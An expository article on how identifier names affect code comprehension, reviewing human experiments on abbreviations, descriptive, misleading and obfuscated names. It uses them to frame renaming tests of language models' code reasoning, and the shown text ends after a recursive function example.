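# Using identifier-naming studies of human programmers to test whether language models reason about code

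## What names do in a program, and what renaming can test

Identifier-naming studies test how the names in a computer program affect a reader's understanding of it. Researchers have run them on human programmers for decades, typically by giving people the same program with different names and measuring how quickly and accurately they work out what it does. More recently, researchers have run the same kind of experiment on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next, and which many programmers now use to write, explain and check software. Part of the interest is practical, because code with good names is the easy case. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), who built a renaming test for language models called Face/Off, are concerned with harder cases: code with poor names, code recovered from a finished program after the original names have been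 lost, and code named to deceive. The experiments also bear on the more general question of whether a model that answers correctly about a program has followed its logic or recognised its names.

### Names, values and renaming

An *identifier* is a name that the programmer chose, whether for a variable, a parameter, a function or a class. The following function, in the language Python, has four of them:

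```python
def total_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for number in numbers:
        if number % 2 == 0:
            total = total + number
    return total
```

A function takes an input and returns a result. This one takes a list of numbers, starts a running total at zero and goes through the list one number at a time. `%` gives the remainder of a division, so the fourth line checks whether the number divides evenly by 2. If it does, the fifth line adds it to the total. Given [3, 4, 6, 9], the function skips 3 and 9, adds 4 and 6, and returns 10. The words `def`, `for`, `in`, `if` and `return` are part of Python, so the programmer can't change them. The programmer does choose the identifiers, which here are `total_even`, `numbers`, `total` and `number`.

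Python's term for attaching a name to a value is *binding*. The Python documentation's *Execution model* lists the constructs that do it, and several appear in these six lines. The `def` line binds `total_even` to the function, and a call to the function binds `numbers` to whatever list the caller supplies. The line `total = 0` binds `total` to zero. The `for` line binds `number` to each item of the list in turn. Bindings can change as the program runs. After the loop processes 4, `total` refers to 4, and after it processes 6, `total` refers to 10. Wherever a name occurs, Python finds its binding and uses the value there. The spelling matters only for matching one occurrence with another, so any spelling will work if every occurrence uses the same one.

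Consistent renaming therefore leaves behaviour alone. OpenDSA's *Alpha-Conversion*, a chapter of an online textbook from Virginia Tech, makes the point by writing one function three times, with a parameter named `x`, then `time`, then `t`; all three versions behave identically. *Semantics-preserving renaming* means replacing a name everywhere it refers to the same thing, so that the program behaves exactly as before. (The new name must not already stand for something else in the function, which is one of several traps in doing this automatically.) Here is `total_even` with *neutral names*, placeholders that give no hint of purpose:

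```python
def func1(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        if var2 % 2 == 0:
            var1 = var1 + var2
    return var1
```

And here it is with *misleading names*, which are meaningful but suggest something the code does not do:

```python
def largest_odd(values):
    largest = 0
    for value in values:
        if value % 2 == 0:
            largest = largest + value
    return largest
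```

All three versions return 10, the sum of the even numbers, for [3, 4, 6, 9]. A reader who trusts the name `largest_odd` answers 9. The wrong answer is easy to spot because it is always odd, while a sum of even numbers is always even. A single answer of 9 would be weak evidence that the name misled the reader, since 9 is also the last and largest number in the list. If the reader gave the largest odd number for many different lists, that would be hard to explain without the name.

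A *naming condition* is a version of a program in an experiment, defined by the kind of names it uses. Experimenters often take misleading names from an unrelated program, called a *donor program*. The names above, for example, could have come from a function that does find the largest odd number. Another condition uses *confusable names*, such as `l1l1` and `l11l`, which are hard for people to tell apart by eye or for a model to tell apart as tokens, the short chunks of text it receives as input.

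### Two sources of information

*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes code as having two channels of information. The formal channel specifies what the computer does, and the natural-language channel, which consists of names and comments, explains the code to people. Programmers read both channels, but computers ignore the second. Names save programmers work. For example, someone who sees a function called `quicksort`, and has reason to believe the name, doesn't need to step through the algorithm.

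Casalnuovo and colleagues describe the difference in terms of probability. For a machine, a piece of code *l* has exactly one interpretation, with probability 1. A person who reads for cues instead forms a distribution *p(m | l)* over possible meanings *m*, and good names raise the probability of the meaning the programmer intended. The name `total_even` concentrates the reader's guesses on the right meaning, `func1` spreads them out, and `largest_odd` moves them to a wrong one.

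Ordinary prose offers no equally clean experiment, because almost any change of wording in English changes the meaning or tone. Even "butter and bread" is not quite "bread and butter". Two versions of a program, however, can be exactly equivalent. *NatGen* (2022), which trained a model to turn deliberately unnatural code back into natural code, attributes this to the precision of the formal channel.

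Names can also convey facts that the logic does not contain. A line that multiplies a price by 0.2 might compute a tax or a tip, and the arithmetic alone doesn't show which. Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues, in *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, count names and comments as the two main sources of information about a program's subject matter. Many functions have no comments, which leaves names as nearly the only source. Removing names can therefore remove legitimate evidence when the question is what a program is for, but the logic is still enough to work out what `total_even` returns for [3, 4, 6, 9].

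### Why readers and models use names

Ruven Brooks proposed in 1983 that programmers understand code by forming hypotheses about it and checking them. They start with a broad guess about the whole program and refine it until their guesses match particular lines. A *beacon* is a familiar feature of code from which a reader guesses what the code does. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) gives two beacons for sorting: a statement inside a loop that swaps two items, and the procedure name `Sort`. Renaming removes only the second, because the swap is part of the program's logic. A beacon can prompt a hypothesis or confirm one the reader already holds, as *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) notes in its review of the field.

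Experimental evidence supports the idea that names act as beacons. In *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002) asked 45 programmers how likely single lines of code were to come from a binary search, a method of finding an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. The header, which contains the name `binarysearch`, got the highest rating, and `mid := (high + low) div 2` scored above the same calculation written as `m := (x + y) div 2`. Novices distinguished little between lines, so the use of beacons seems to come with experience.

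In Brooks's account, readers should reject a hypothesis when they cannot find code to support it. Someone who starts from the name `largest_odd` should look for a comparison that keeps the larger of two numbers, and instead find a loop that adds. But *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), a systematic review, found that programmers may not check the assumptions they draw from such cues, and that misleading cues can then produce a false understanding, so a human reader can also answer 9.

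Language models have a different reason to pick up on names, which lies in how they learn. Abram Hindle, Earl Barr and colleagues proposed in *On the Naturalness of Software* that the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive, and therefore statistically predictable. They tested this with n-gram models, which predict each token of a text from the few tokens before it, and measured the average surprise per token, or cross-entropy:

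*H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)*

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A value of 8 bits corresponds to a choice among 256 equally likely tokens, and 2 bits to a choice among four. For English, the figure fell from about 10 bits to just under 8 as the model used more preceding tokens. For Java code, it fell below 2 bits in some cases.

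A good deal of that regularity comes from the individual project, including its vocabulary, and not just from Java's rigid grammar, since a model trained on one Java project predicted unseen parts of that project better than it predicted other Java projects. Today's language models are far more powerful than n-gram models, but they also learn by predicting code that people wrote, in which names and logic usually agree. For example, a test for divisibility by 2 is likely to follow a header that contains `total_even`. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the use of these correlations as expected and often beneficial. They are concerned with what happens when a name is missing or contradicts the code.

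### What a changed answer shows

The most direct way to test this is *output prediction*, which means stating exactly what a program returns for a given input without running it. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) chose this task in *When Names Disappear* because a model that relies on program structure alone should in principle perform the same after renaming. Experimenters can also mark answers easily by running the program and comparing the results.

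Let *P* be the original program and *P′* the renamed one. Renaming preserves behaviour, so *P(x) = P′(x)* for every input *x*, and the same answer is correct for both. The experimenter gives a model each version with the same input and instructions. A model whose answers depended only on the program's behaviour would answer the same way both times, so a systematic difference between the answers comes from the names, which are all the experimenter changed.

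The word "systematically" matters because many models choose their output partly at random and can give two answers to the same question. Experimenters therefore repeat each item (Le and colleagues ran each one five times) and average over many programs. They usually report the *renaming drop*, which is accuracy with original names minus accuracy with changed names on the same programs. If a model gets 90 of 100 programs right with original names and 78 with misleading ones, the drop is 12 percentage points. The drop can be zero even when individual answers change, for example if ten go from right to wrong and another ten go from wrong to right.

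A drop in accuracy after renaming shows that the names affected the answers, but not how. Replacing `total_even` with `func1` removes a clue, and replacing it with `largest_odd` supplies a false one. Shen and colleagues point out that lower accuracy alone does not show whether a lost clue or a misleading one is responsible. Confusable names may also cause errors because the reader mixes them up. The specific wrong answer a model gives helps distinguish these causes. An answer of 9 fits the false name, whereas 4 looks more like a mistake in following the loop.

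The absence of a drop after renaming is weaker evidence than it looks. Renaming doesn't change the test `% 2 == 0`, and a loop that adds things up is among the most common patterns in programming, so a model might recognise the function from its structure without tracing it. A model may also reproduce a remembered answer because of *contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in its training data. Contamination can also enlarge a drop if the original names trigger recall. To check for contamination, Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often models returned the answers to the old inputs.

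The type of model tested also matters. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Given `largest_odd`, it can write down the value of `largest` after each pass through the loop (0, 4, 10, 10) and read off the result. A model that answers immediately doesn't write out these steps, so a drop measured in one kind of model may not appear in the other.

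### Why the human experiments matter

None of this yet shows a failure to reason, because competent people use names too. Shen and colleagues say that neither humans nor models should be expected to ignore them. A programmer who sees `largest_odd`, expects a search for a maximum, then reads the loop and answers 10 has both used the name and reasoned about the code. One who answers 9 has relied on the expectation alone. Whether that is ever sensible is a separate dispute, since most names in real code are accurate.

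The experiments on people help in two ways. First, they provide name changes that researchers have already tried on readers. Lawrie and colleagues, for instance, compared full words, abbreviations and single initials, a finer scale than names versus no names. More drastic changes come from *obfuscation*, which makes code harder to understand without changing its behaviour. Companies use it to protect their source code. Some methods replace names, while others, such as *control-flow flattening*, cut the code into pieces and run them through an artificial dispatcher. Because these methods are meant to hinder human understanding, *From Obfuscation to Comprehension* (2015) proposed using them to study it, and found that they drew attention to identifier naming, which discussions of code comprehension had tended to leave aside.

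Human studies also give a sense of scale. If a model's score drops 12 points after renaming, the drop is hard to interpret on its own. If capable programmers lose about as much on the same programs under similar conditions, the misleading names make the task harder for readers in general, and the model shows no special weakness. If the programmers lose only a point or two, the model depends on the names far more than the task requires.

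## What people lose when names get worse

Programmers generally do worse when names get worse, but the loss is moderate and varies with the program, the task and the names that change. Reading a program once affects how someone reads it the second time, so researchers compare either different people on the same program or the same people on different programs. The names in these experiments are short, vague or accidentally poor. Separate experiments study deliberate obfuscation.

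### Words, abbreviations and single letters

Lawrie and colleagues showed 128 participants, about a quarter of them students, twelve functions of 8 to 36 lines. Six were textbook algorithms, such as quicksort, and six came from production code. The researchers removed the comments, masked the function names, and wrote three versions of each function, with variable names as full words, abbreviations or initials. In a function that finds prime numbers, for example, one list was named `isPrimeNumber`, `isPriNum` or `pn`. Participants read the code for a minute or two, then described what it did without being able to see it. Two of the researchers scored the descriptions from 0 to 5.

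The average score was 3.91 with full words, 3.72 with abbreviations and 3.10 with single letters. Single letters scored significantly lower than the other two (chance alone would rarely produce such a gap), but full words and abbreviations did not differ significantly. Naming made a significant difference in only three of the twelve functions, and full words did not significantly beat abbreviations in any of them. Names may still have mattered in the other nine. Real differences could have been missed because each version of each function had only about 30 readers and the researchers set a strict threshold to account for making 36 comparisons.

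Two of the functions show why the effect of names differs so much between programs. Scores were generally lower with single-letter names, but quicksort was the exception, and Lawrie and colleagues think that people recognised it from its structure alone. Readers of the prime-number function scored 4.98 out of 5 when it was called `isPrimeNumber`, a name that almost states what the function does. A test made up of famous algorithms could therefore miss the effect of names, and one made up of functions with such revealing names could exaggerate it.

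Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, measured speed instead. Their participants were 72 professional developers with an average of 14 years' experience. Each looked for mistakes in three 15-line functions in the language C#, one with words, one with three-letter abbreviations and one with letters assigned in alphabetical order. The mistakes were *semantic defects*: the code ran, but did not do what it was supposed to do. One of the functions, rewritten here in Python, looks like this with letters:

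```python
def a(b):
    c = ['{', '}']
    d = []
    for e in b:
        if e in c:
            c.append(e)
    return d
```

The function should collect all the curly brackets in a text. It finds them, but adds them to `c`, the list of characters to look for, instead of `d`, the list of results. With names like `brackets` and `found`, the faulty line would read `brackets.append(character)`, and the mistake would be easier to notice.

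The median time to find a defect was about 85 seconds when identifiers were words, 99 when they were abbreviations and 100 when they were single letters. On average, the professional developers worked about 20% faster with words, but individual results varied widely. The standardised effect, Cohen's *d*z, which measures the average difference relative to how much it varies from person to person, was 0.32. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

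Abbreviations did nearly as well as words in the first experiment but no better than letters in the second, probably because the researchers made them differently. Lawrie and colleagues used conventional short forms, such as `len` for `length`, and asked a professional programmer about the doubtful cases. Hofmeister and colleagues mostly used a mechanical rule. Feitelson points out in *Considerations and Pitfalls for Reducing Threats to the Validity of Controlled Experiments* that this rule turned `start` into `str`, which programmers usually read as "string", a piece of text. In that function `str` was a list of numbers, so the abbreviation was unintentionally misleading.

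People may also be able to work around abbreviations. *Fixing Faults in C and Java Source Code* (Scanniello, Risi and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments comparing abbreviations with full words, with 100 participants in all, most of them students. The experiments found no overall difference in how long people took to fix faults, how well they fixed them or how efficiently they worked. The researchers also observed six professional developers at work. With abbreviated names, they searched more methodically and looked at more of the code, and they seldom expanded the abbreviations. People can therefore get the same scores while reading the code differently. For language models, abbreviations are a mild test at best, and coping with them is little evidence that a model reasons about code.

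### Descriptive names and the demands of the task

Single letters are an extreme case, since most programmers choose between ordinary words. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) compared short names, mostly single words, with more descriptive names of two or three words. In a program that converts names from one style of writing to another, `result` became `convertedInput` and `capitalize` became `capitalizeFirstLetter`.

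It wasn't obvious that the longer names would help. Long names take up more of a reader's short-term memory, and Lawrie and colleagues had found that recall of identifiers fell by 1.4% for each extra syllable. But a descriptive name can save the reader from working out and remembering what a variable is for.

The analysis covered 88 Java developers with a median age of 23, most of whom had a computer science degree or were studying for one. They read four 27-line programs, written for the experiment, through a window that showed seven lines at a time. They looked for a semantic defect in two of the programs and a syntax error in the other two. A syntax error, such as a missing bracket, breaks the rules of the language, and a reader can find it without knowing what the program is for.

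Developers found semantic defects 29.5 seconds faster with the descriptive names, an improvement of about 14%. The effect was small (*d*z = 0.27) and only just significant (*p* = 0.048, against a threshold of 0.05). With descriptive names, developers also changed reading direction 24% less often, which suggests they had less need to go back and check what something meant. For syntax errors, the names made no significant difference to speed or to reading. The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, so the study could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

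The syntax errors were a useful control. If longer names had simply made the text easier or harder to scan, they should have changed performance on both tasks. The pattern suggests that names matter when the reader has to work out meaning. Someone testing a language model can add a similar control by asking a question about the same renamed code that doesn't depend on what the names mean. If the model does worse on that question too, the new names may be making the code harder to process as text.

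People took longer to find a semantic defect when names were short rather than descriptive, but the number of failed attempts to report it did not differ significantly. This may be partly because Schankin and colleagues excluded anyone who needed more than three attempts or ten minutes, which removed many of the people who might have failed because of poor names. A tester who looks only at human accuracy could conclude that names hardly matter, even though poor names slow people down. A model that has to answer immediately can't take an extra half minute, so the same difficulty might show up as wrong answers.

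Descriptive names may help experienced developers more. Among the 43 developers with at least seven years of programming, average time fell from 208 to 160 seconds with descriptive names (*d*z = 0.52). Among the 45 with less experience, it fell from 238 to 226 seconds, which was not significant. But Schankin and colleagues did not test whether the benefit differed between the two groups, and they say their analysis can't settle it. Similar true effects can still produce a significant result in one group and not in the other.

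By contrast, Lawrie and colleagues had found that uninformative names hurt people more if they were less comfortable with the programming languages. The two results may be compatible, since Lawrie's experiment took words away and the other added detail to words that were already there. Perhaps almost everyone needs a name with some meaning, but it takes experience to get much out of a more precise one. Neither experiment tested that explanation, but it is a reason to be careful with any single figure for "the human effect", which depends on both the people and the names.

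### When the original names are the problem

All of this assumes that the original names are good. Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, found by accident how often that assumption fails. They took six methods (functions that belong to a class) from widely used Java libraries and asked nine professional developers from one company in Israel to explain what the methods did. The methods worked on text and lists, so understanding them required no specialist knowledge. The researchers replaced each method's own name with `xxx` because they were studying variable names.

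Each developer saw some methods with their original variable names from the start and others with the names replaced by `a`, `b`, `c` and so on. After the developer answered, or after ten minutes, the experimenter revealed the original names of either the parameters or the local variables (those a method creates for its own use), and later revealed the rest. The table gives the range of times, in minutes, that developers took to give their first correct explanation.

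| Method | What it does | Original names | Letters first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | Reverses part of a list | 2.5–8 | 7–19 | Significantly slower with letters |
| `indexOfAny` | Finds the first of several pieces of text | 2–7 | 12.5–22 | Significantly slower with letters |
| `substringsBetween` | Extracts the text between two markers | 6–15 | 15–18 | Significantly slower with letters |
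| `replaceChars` | Replaces individual characters with others | 4.5–10 | 8–12 | Two of four people wrong with original names |
| `repeat` | Repeats a piece of text | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 | No significant difference |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | Shortens text by replacing its middle | Similar | Similar | One person gave up and one was wrong with original names |

Nine people can produce a significant result if the groups hardly overlap. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which in effect pairs each person who had the original names with each person who started with letters, and counts the pairs in which the first person was slower. There was one such pair for `reverse` and none for `indexOfAny`. These gaps are much larger than the 14% or 20% in the other experiments, but the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Here the developers had to work out the purpose of a method with no name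 and no comments, whereas Hofmeister and colleagues, for example, supplied comments describing what each function should do.

In the other three methods, the original names gave no clear advantage, and in two of them they seem to have done harm. The parameters of `replaceChars` include `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Three of the four developers who saw these names from the start thought at first that the method replaced one piece of text with another. In fact it replaces characters one by one. Given the text "banana", the search characters "ab" and the replacements "xy", it turns every *a* into *x* and every *b* into *y*, and returns "yxnxnx". If it searched for "ab" as a sequence, it would return "banana" unchanged, because that sequence doesn't occur in the text. One of the three developers corrected the mistake after studying the code, and the other two never did.

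Everyone who began with letters instead of names got `replaceChars` right. They saw some of the original names later in the session, so it is too simple to say that they did better without them. They had spent time on the logic first, which may have protected them from the wrong guess, though with so few people it is hard to be sure.

The fault in `abbreviateMiddle` was clearer. A variable whose name referred to a target string held a number, which the method used to work out how much of the original text to keep. Developers also asked "length of what?" about the method's parameter `length`. The names in `repeat` were merely vague. Avidan and Feitelson did not choose any of these methods to illustrate bad naming, and say they hadn't realised how poor the names were when the experiment began.

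Testers of language models also risk using misleading names, because they often need real programs with real names. Replacing a misleading name with a neutral one can improve the model's answer, which makes the renaming drop for that program negative. An average over many programs can hide this, so it helps to have a few programmers check the original names before treating them as the good condition, and to look at the drop for each program.

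Experimenters can also create a contradiction when they mean to remove information. Feitelson gives the example of a 1984 experiment by Soloway and Ehrlich on the rule that a variable's name should reflect its function. Participants had to fill in a missing `<` or `>` in a program that went through a series of numbers. The program was meant to find the smallest number, but it stored the result in a variable called `max`. The only clue to its real purpose was that `max` started at 999999, which makes sense when searching for the smallest number. Someone who filled in `>` had followed a false name over one inconspicuous clue. That mistake is little evidence of what readers lose when names are merely uninformative.

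### Which names people use

Avidan and Feitelson also asked whether the names of parameters or of local variables had been more useful. Developers chose parameters in 79% of cases. In `reverse` and `indexOfAny`, everyone who started with letters instead of names reached the right answer only after seeing the parameter names, whether those came before or after the local variable names. In `reverse`, the parameter name `endIndexExclusive` means that the reversal stops just before that position. The code already shows this with a `- 1`, but everyone who started with letters missed its significance until the name drew their attention to it. A reader who misses it would think the function reverses one more item than it does.

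The advantage of parameters has several possible explanations. Programmers may choose parameter names more carefully because anyone who uses the method sees them. The names also appear at the top of the method, where they can shape a reader's first guess. A reader can often work out what a local variable holds from the code that computes it, but a parameter's value comes from outside the method. The question "what does this method do?" may also have favoured parameters, because it is largely about the method's inputs and result.

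The times support the ranking less firmly than the developers' opinions do. The Shape of Code blog post *Experimental method for measuring benefits of identifier naming* reanalyses the data with a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between methods. Developers took 268 seconds longer when the parameters came first and 342 seconds longer when the local variables came first, compared with those who had the original names throughout. Both delays are substantial, but the 74-second gap is smaller than the standard error of either estimate (106 and 125 seconds), so it could easily be noise.

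In some methods, the words in a variable's name mattered more than whether it was a parameter or a local variable. The useful clues in `substringsBetween` were "open" and "close", which appeared in both the parameters `open` and `close` and the local variables `openLen` and `closeLen`, so either set of names was enough. A tester who renames only the parameters of such a function leaves the clues in the local variables, and could wrongly conclude that parameter names don't matter.

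*Meaningful Identifier Names*, by Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues, tested whether some variables can have single-letter names without harm. The study gave 56 students a page-long Java function with a defect to fix. One version had full names, another had letters for the loop variables and a related local variable, and a third had letters for the parameters and the most important list. The defect was fixed by 11 of the 17 students who saw full names and 18 of the 21 who saw the third version.

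The odds of success were 3.27 times as high with letters as with names, but the sample was too small to establish an advantage. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 15.8, so the data are compatible with letters making success anywhere from somewhat less likely to far more likely. In a second task, on a short function that counts bits, about as many students succeeded with letters (8 of 28) as with names (7 of 26). Most students in both groups failed, and better names have little chance to help when a program is too hard for its readers. Beniamini and colleagues interpret their results as a failure to find a difference, not as proof that there is none.

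When the same students compared versions of other functions, majorities of 71% to 82% preferred longer names. People's reading preferences evidently don't reliably predict what helps them in a particular task.

Single letters can also carry meaning. In an online survey by Beniamini and colleagues, programmers strongly associated `i`, `j` and `k` with loop counters, `s` with strings and `t` with time. The initials that Lawrie and colleagues used could also hint at the original word, which is why Feitelson recommends assigning letters in alphabetical order. Even then, the ninth variable becomes `i`, which can mislead readers if it isn't a loop counter.

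### How far the results reach

Most of these experiments used few people or few programs. Avidan and Feitelson tested only nine professionals, all men from the same company. Schankin and colleagues tested more people but used only four programs, and Feitelson finds a flaw in one of these. The program's defect was a call to a function that makes a letter lower-case, where it should have called one that capitalises it. The program had no need for the lower-case function and never called the other, so an alert reader could spot the mistake whatever the names were. Experiments with students raise a further doubt, since several studies have found that students and professionals understand code differently.

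*Put The "Code" Back In "Code Comprehension Study"* (Chin and Holmes, 2026) collects such problems to explain why research on code comprehension so often contradicts itself. Chin and Holmes then analysed 604,000 methods from 49 large software projects in five languages, without testing any readers. They mainly suspect method length, because longer methods tend to have more identifiers, branches and calls to other functions. Researchers who conclude that one of these makes code hard to understand may really have measured the effect of length. Chin and Holmes did not measure the quality of names, which they considered too subjective to compare across so many projects.

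When a renaming experiment uses two versions of a program with the same lines in the same order, length can't explain why people do better on one of them. Length can affect the results when a researcher compares different programs, for instance to argue that names matter more in production code than in textbook algorithms. Length also limits how far the findings extend. Chin and Holmes classed methods of 39 lines or more as large, and these contained about a third of all the lines in their collection. Lawrie, Hofmeister, Schankin, Avidan and their colleagues used nothing that long. Readers of a longer function have more to remember and may depend more on names, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

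Researchers also disagree about how to measure understanding. Time is convenient, but Chin and Holmes cite studies in which it did not correlate with correctness, and others in which professionals took longer than students and did better. Opinions are no more reliable, as the students who preferred long names show. Feitelson argues that the task effectively defines what an experiment means by comprehension, and distinguishes several levels. Finding a syntax error only requires parsing the code, predicting what it prints requires interpreting individual instructions, and describing its purpose requires understanding the whole. Saying "it checks whether a number is prime" therefore shows a higher level of comprehension than accurately describing each step in the loop.

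The task people were given matters when comparing language models with these human results. Lawrie and colleagues asked people what code was for, as did Avidan and Feitelson. In the experiments with semantic defects, people had to compare what code did with what it should have done. Names can help a great deal with such questions, whereas people can predict output from the logic alone. The losses in these experiments may therefore overstate how much worse people would get at predicting output, at least with neutral names and short inputs.

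Output prediction can still be a good test of comprehension. Feitelson cites an early study by Dunsmore and Roper that found tasks based on mentally running the code to be among the best measures of comprehension, though he calls its results preliminary. He also notes that when a loop runs many times, working out what it does can be easier than following every step. Tracing `total_even` through four numbers takes a few seconds. With four hundred numbers, most people would stop tracing, decide that the function adds up the even ones, and add those up themselves. A name like `largest_odd` would then be much more likely to mislead them.

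## What people lose when code is obfuscated

Obfuscation tools replace names to slow down an attacker who has a copy of a program and wants to understand or alter it. Experiments on obfuscation therefore show what happens when programmers lose meaningful names altogether, sometimes across a whole program. One recent experiment also asked participants to predict the output of short functions, and researchers have since given the same functions to language models.

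### Attacking a renamed program

In *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013) report five experiments with 74 students from four universities. The students attacked two Java programs, a 1,215-line car-racing game and a 1,030-line chat program. They worked from decompiled code (source code reconstructed from a finished program) and could run the programs as often as they liked.

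Each program came with two understanding tasks and two change tasks. In the racing game, students had to give the width in pixels of the entrance to the refuelling area and find the lines that counted completed laps. They then had to change the code so that the car could cut across the central island and the fuel didn't run down. The researchers checked the changes by testing the altered program.

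One obfuscation replaced identifiers with random names. The other added *opaque predicates*, conditions whose result is known when the code is obfuscated but is hard for a reader to work out. A simple example is `x * (x + 1) % 2 == 0`, which is true for every whole number because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The obfuscator puts the real code behind such a condition and fills the other branch, which never runs, with bogus code. Ceccato and colleagues used harder conditions than this example, and the additions more than tripled the length of both programs, while renaming left the length unchanged.

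Every student worked on both programs, with a different version each time. The table gives the number of tasks they got right and the average time in minutes they spent on those tasks.

| Students | Versions compared | Understanding: correct | Understanding: minutes | Change: correct | Change: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's | Original names / renamed | 11 of 18 / 8 of 20 | 7.4 / 19.0 | 15 of 18 / 8 of 20 | 11.4 / 14.8 |
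| 22 PhD | Original names / renamed | 23 of 38 / 27 of 44 | 4.8 / 12.5 | 33 of 38 / 24 of 40 | 4.5 / 9.9 |
| 16 master's | Original code / opaque predicates | 20 of 32 / 19 of 28 | 4.2 / 5.2 | 21 of 32 / 22 of 28 | 5.6 / 8.6 |
| 13 master's | Renamed / opaque predicates | 8 of 22 / 13 of 25 | 19.3 / 17.8 | 6 of 8 / 9 of 12 | 11.5 / 11.3 |
| 13 bachelor's | Renamed / opaque predicates | 12 of 24 / 12 of 24 | 32.9 / 17.9 | 0 of 17 / 2 of 21 | Too few to compare |

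Renaming made the programs much harder to change. Across the first two experiments, students succeeded at 86% of change tasks with the original names and 53% with random ones. Their success on understanding tasks fell only from 61% to 55%, a drop that could easily be chance, but correct answers took about two and a half times as long.

Opaque predicates hindered programmers less than renaming did, although they made the code look far more complicated. They had no significant effect on success in the third experiment, and added about three minutes to the time needed to make a correct change. The direct comparisons with renaming are less decisive. Understanding tasks took nearly twice as long with renaming as with opaque predicates in the last experiment, but there was no significant difference in the fourth.

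The students' answers to a questionnaire help explain why renaming was so effective. Their main difficulty was finding the right part of the program, and few had trouble understanding or changing it once they found it. Someone who wants unlimited fuel can search for the word "fuel" in the original code, but renaming removes that word. Opaque predicates leave it in place, and running the program shows which branches are real.

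A 15-line function contains nothing to search for, so the drop from 86% to 53% is a poor guide to how much renaming should hurt output prediction. It would be a better comparison for a model that has to navigate a whole program. Even then, the effect of renaming depends heavily on the task and the people. In the first experiment, the fastest correct answer to one question about the chat program took 1 minute with the original names and 25 minutes with random ones. In the second experiment, the times were 1 minute and 5 minutes.

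Hänsch, Schankin and colleagues (2018), in *Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently*, partly repeated these experiments with 66 students, using the same two programs and slightly different obfuscations. Both obfuscations made the code harder to understand. Experienced programmers still did better than inexperienced ones, but their lead was much smaller on obfuscated code. That makes sense if experienced readers gain more from beacons and so lose more when these disappear. Ceccato and colleagues had similarly found that practice in the first session made students noticeably more efficient in the second when the code was clear, but barely helped when it was obfuscated.

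The evidence on experience is not entirely consistent, however. Ceccato and colleagues found no significant sign that obfuscation affected bachelor's, master's and PhD students differently. Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues also point out in *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students* (2026) that Hänsch and colleagues assigned students to four groups at random without balancing their skills. With about 16 students in each group, differences in ability could easily distort the results. Ceccato and colleagues had used past exam grades to make their groups comparable.

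Few of these experiments include experts. Zhang and colleagues found 13 reverse-engineering experiments with bachelor's or master's students, and only four of those experiments also tested more experienced people. Not all obfuscation experiments involve names. In *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs*, Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2025) tested control-flow flattening on 152 master's students without renaming anything.

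### Predicting what obfuscated functions return

The experiment in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) was much closer to the tests that researchers give language models. It used ten Python and ten JavaScript functions from HumanEval-X, a collection of short programming problems. Each function had fewer than 15 lines but several decision points, so its output was rarely obvious at a glance.

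Fifty computer science undergraduates each had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions, with pencil and paper but no way to run the code. The researchers made five versions of every function and never showed a student more than one version of any function. They collected 600 answers, about six for each version of each function.

The neutral names were placeholders such as `var_bc5a`, which are harder to tell apart than `var0` and `var1`. The misleading names came from unrelated code. The fourth version flattened the control flow but kept the original variable names, and the fifth combined flattening with neutral names.

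| Version | Correct, both languages | Accuracy | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 53 of 131 | 40.46% | 29 of 67 (43%) | 24 of 64 (38%) |
| Neutral names | 41 of 106 | 38.68% | 10 of 47 (21%) | 31 of 59 (53%) |
| Misleading names | 46 of 121 | 38.02% | 16 of 61 (26%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Flattened | 42 of 123 | 34.15% | 16 of 62 (26%) | 26 of 61 (43%) |
| Flattened, neutral names | 37 of 119 | 31.09% | 10 of 63 (16%) | 27 of 56 (48%) |

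On average, new names lowered students' scores by about 2 percentage points, and flattening lowered them by 6. But the flattening tool also introduced new names. In one JavaScript function, it replaced the comparison `x == y` with a call to `VuwWxy['mZikr']`, so the reader had to look up a meaningless name to find out that the code compared two values. The tool also rewrote some numbers in hexadecimal, which writes 1 as `0x1`, and some students answered "0x0" or "I don't know". Part of the loss from flattening may therefore come from new names and unfamiliar notation.

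Students took about 140 seconds per answer with the original names and about a minute longer with any other version. Renaming alone slowed them about as much as flattening did, though it affected accuracy less. The averages are somewhat unreliable because a few students spent many minutes on a single question, in one case about 20.

Most students probably didn't run out of time. Twelve answers at 200 seconds each take 40 minutes, well short of the 75 allowed. Many seem to have guessed instead of tracing the code. One of the functions, written here in Python, works like this:

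```python
def myFunct(n):
    if n == 0 or n == 1:
        return 0
    if n == 2:
        return 1
    return myFunct(n - 1) + myFunct(n - 2) + myFunct(n - 3)
```

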